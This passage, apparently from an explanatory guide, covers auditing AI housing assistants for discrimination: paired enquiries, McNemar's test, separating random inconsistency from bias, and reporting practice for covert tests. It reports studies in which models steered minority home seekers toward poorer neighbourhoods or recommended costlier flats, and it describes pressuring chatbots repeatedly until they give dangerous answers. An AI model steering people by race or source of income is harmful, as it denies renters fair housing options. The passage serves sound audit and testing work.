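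The researcher's expectations can also affect an automated test. If she expects bias, she may count a vague reply to the Black persona as a refusal and a similar reply to the white persona as an offer. She can prevent this by writing the follow-up messages in advance and hiding the names from whoever scores the replies.

### Two hundred pairs of enquiries

Suppose a tester sends 200 pairs of enquiries to a landlord's AI leasing assistant. The two messages in each pair are identical except for the persona's name, and she sends them in random order. She records whether the assistant offers each persona a flat.

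| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both personas offered a flat | 150 |
| Neither offered a flat | 14 |
| Only the first persona offered a flat | 26 |
| Only the second persona offered a flat | 10 |

The gross rate is the share of pairs in which the assistant favoured the first persona, which is 26 out of 200, or 13%. The net difference subtracts the 10 pairs in which it favoured the second persona, which gives (26 − 10) / 200, or 8 percentage points. Comparing total offers gives the same net difference, since the first persona got 176 offers out of 200 (88%) and the second got 160 (80%).

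To find out whether chance could explain that difference, the tester can use McNemar's test, which looks only at the 36 pairs that split. If the name made no difference, each of these pairs would be equally likely to favour either persona, like the toss of a coin. In 36 tosses, heads come up 18 times on average, with a standard deviation of 3 (half the square root of 36). The first persona won 26 of these pairs, which is 8 more than expected, or 2.67 standard deviations. McNemar's statistic is the square of that number, about 7.1. The usual formula gives the same result more directly:

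(26 − 10)² / (26 + 10) = 256 / 36 ≈ 7.1

Researchers commonly treat anything above 3.84 as significant, because chance alone produces a value that high only about 5% of the time. Chance produces 7.1 or more only about 1% of the time, so the tester has good evidence that the assistant favours the first persona, though the true net difference could be anywhere from about 2 to 14 points.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare this kind of test to a trial. The assumption that the name makes no difference works like a legal presumption, and whoever wants to overturn it has the burden of proof. If 36 of 200 pairs split, the first persona would have to win at least 24, a net difference of 6 points, before the result passed the 3.84 threshold. A true difference of 3 points would usually go undetected, so a tester who finds nothing has not shown that the assistant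 treats everyone alike.

Even a clear result doesn't show why the assistant behaved as it did. Cen and Alur point out that testers cannot learn what the developer intended by querying a system from outside. The landlord might have told the assistant to prefer certain names, or the assistant might prefer them without anyone having noticed.

### When identical personas get different answers

The landlord could reply that the assistant sometimes treats two identical customers differently. Suppose it offers a flat to 90% of the people who ask, at random. The chance that one of two identical personas gets an offer and the other does not is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. In 200 pairs, that averages 36 splits, 18 in each direction. The gross rate is 9%, although nobody has discriminated. With 18 splits each way, the net difference and McNemar's statistic are both zero.

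Most of the 13% gross rate in the earlier example could therefore be noise. A tester who reports only the gross rate may make an assistant that answers at random look biased. The risk is greater if she runs a single pair, because this assistant would favour her first persona 9% of the time and she would have nothing to compare that result with. Fair housing groups sometimes build a case on a few visits, but they usually have other evidence, such as a manager's false statement about a particular apartment.

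Human landlords also give inconsistent answers. HUD describes a study that sent 6,833 pairs of e-mails to landlords to compare how they treated same-sex and heterosexual couples. In gross terms, landlords favoured the heterosexual couple over a gay couple in 15.9% of tests and over a lesbian couple in 15.6%, but the net difference was significant only for gay couples.

An AI tester can measure the noise directly, which a housing tester can rarely do because a landlord would notice well before 200 visits. Alongside the 200 pairs with different names, she can send 200 pairs in which both names suggest the same group. If the same-group pairs split 18 to 18 and the original pairs split 26 to 10, random variation is a poor explanation for the difference.

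### Tests of AI housing advice

Researchers have already adapted housing tests to language models. In 2024, Liu and colleagues sent 168,000 prompts to GPT-4 about renting and buying in the ten largest American cities where minorities form the majority. The prompts varied the home seeker's race, gender, sexuality, family status and source of income. According to Lo's summary, GPT-4 steered minority home seekers towards neighbourhoods with fewer opportunities and tended to assume that a person was white unless the prompt said otherwise. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

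In 2026 Samad and colleagues tested seven models in four cities, with prompts that gave progressively more context. They found that steering varied a great deal by city and did not seem to be a fixed property of a model, so a tester who finds no steering in Boston should not assume that the same model is fair in Houston.

Lo's own study, from September 2026, covered only New York but measured more precisely what a renter stood to lose. Liu and Samad had asked models where someone should live, whereas Lo gave each model 120 real listings and asked it to recommend five to an invented renter with a fixed budget, a minimum number of bedrooms and a maximum commute. Lo invented 150 renters, tried each with no name, a white-sounding name, a Black-sounding name and a housing voucher, and repeated every request three times. Two models came from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, and Lo tested the two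 more expensive ones on only 60 of the renters.

Lo made 48 planned comparisons between these versions. Chance alone would produce two or three apparent effects at the usual 5% threshold, so Lo applied a stricter one. Only one difference met it, and that difference favoured the renter. Anthropic's model chose slightly cheaper apartments when a renter mentioned a voucher. On the main measures, repeating the same request changed the recommendations more than changing the renter's identity did.

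In 39% of the models' recommendations, the list contained another apartment that was cheaper and closer to work and had at least as many bedrooms. The better apartment typically cost $900 a month less, though the sample was drawn mostly from the expensive end of the market. A paired test would miss this problem because it compares two personas and cannot detect advice that is equally poor for everyone.

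Lo also found that this failure rate depended strongly on the design of the test. The share of recommendations with a clearly better alternative ranged from 17.6% to 51.1% as the number and mix of listings changed. The gap between the recommended rents and the cheapest suitable ones stayed between $518 and $564 a month. Anyone who quotes the 39% should therefore also describe the kind of list that produced it.

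Lo's findings are consistent with the earlier ones, because a model might rank a fixed list of apartments fairly and still suggest different neighbourhoods to different people when asked an open question.

None of these studies shows what a renter gets from a particular company's service. All three sent prompts to models, but a housing service also has to interpret the request, search a changing set of listings and decide which ones the model sees. The bias could arise at any of those steps. The landlord may also add rules, as Harbor Group's refusal of vouchers suggests. Lo tested models through developers' interfaces to hold the listings fixed, and accepted that the results would not describe any product. Lo also planned a small test of ChatGPT, Perplexity and the Gemini app but did not carry it out.

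Unlike a test of the model alone, a covert test of the finished service shows what customers receive. But if a cheap apartment is missing from the answer, the tester cannot tell whether the model left it out or was never given the listing. She could look for a problem in the service first, then test the model alone to see whether the problem comes from there.

### What a covert test should publish

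A tester should publish how many attempts she made, including trial runs and abandoned conversations. Lo reports 9,945 attempted requests, of which 9,601 gave usable answers, and lists the planned parts of the study that were never carried out. Lo also wrote down the hypotheses and methods before collecting data. A covert tester can do the same without warning the company by leaving a sealed plan with a university.

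She should then give the number of failures per attempt at each level of pressure. For example, she might report dangerous answers in 4 of 400 conversations in which she asked once, 18 of 400 in which she reworded the question once, and 90 of 400 in which she kept trying for an hour. A parent could look at the first two figures and a security team at the third. The overall rate of 9% would describe none of these situations. For a paired test, she should publish all four numbers in the table, since readers cannot work out the net difference from the gross rate alone.

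Even a test that finds no failures should report the number of attempts. By a rule of thumb, the true failure rate could still be as high as three divided by that number, so after 300 safe answers it could be as high as 1%. This rule applies only if the attempts are independent. In one of its studies, OpenAI reports no copying in more than 68,000 outputs, but the prompts concerned only 710 articles. If each article counts as one attempt, the rate could still be as high as about 0.4%, which is more than 40,000 of the 10.8 million articles in the lawsuit.

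Complete transcripts let other people check how the tester scored the answers and how hard she pushed the system. She may have to withhold some text, such as working instructions for a weapon, but she should still count those conversations in her results and let an independent reviewer read them.

She should also name the model version, the app, the type of account and any settings she changed. Companies often update a chatbot without announcing it, and the app may not show exactly which version is running. If she can't find out the version, she should give the date and time of every conversation, so that the company can look it up and nobody mistakes a repaired fault for one that customers still face.
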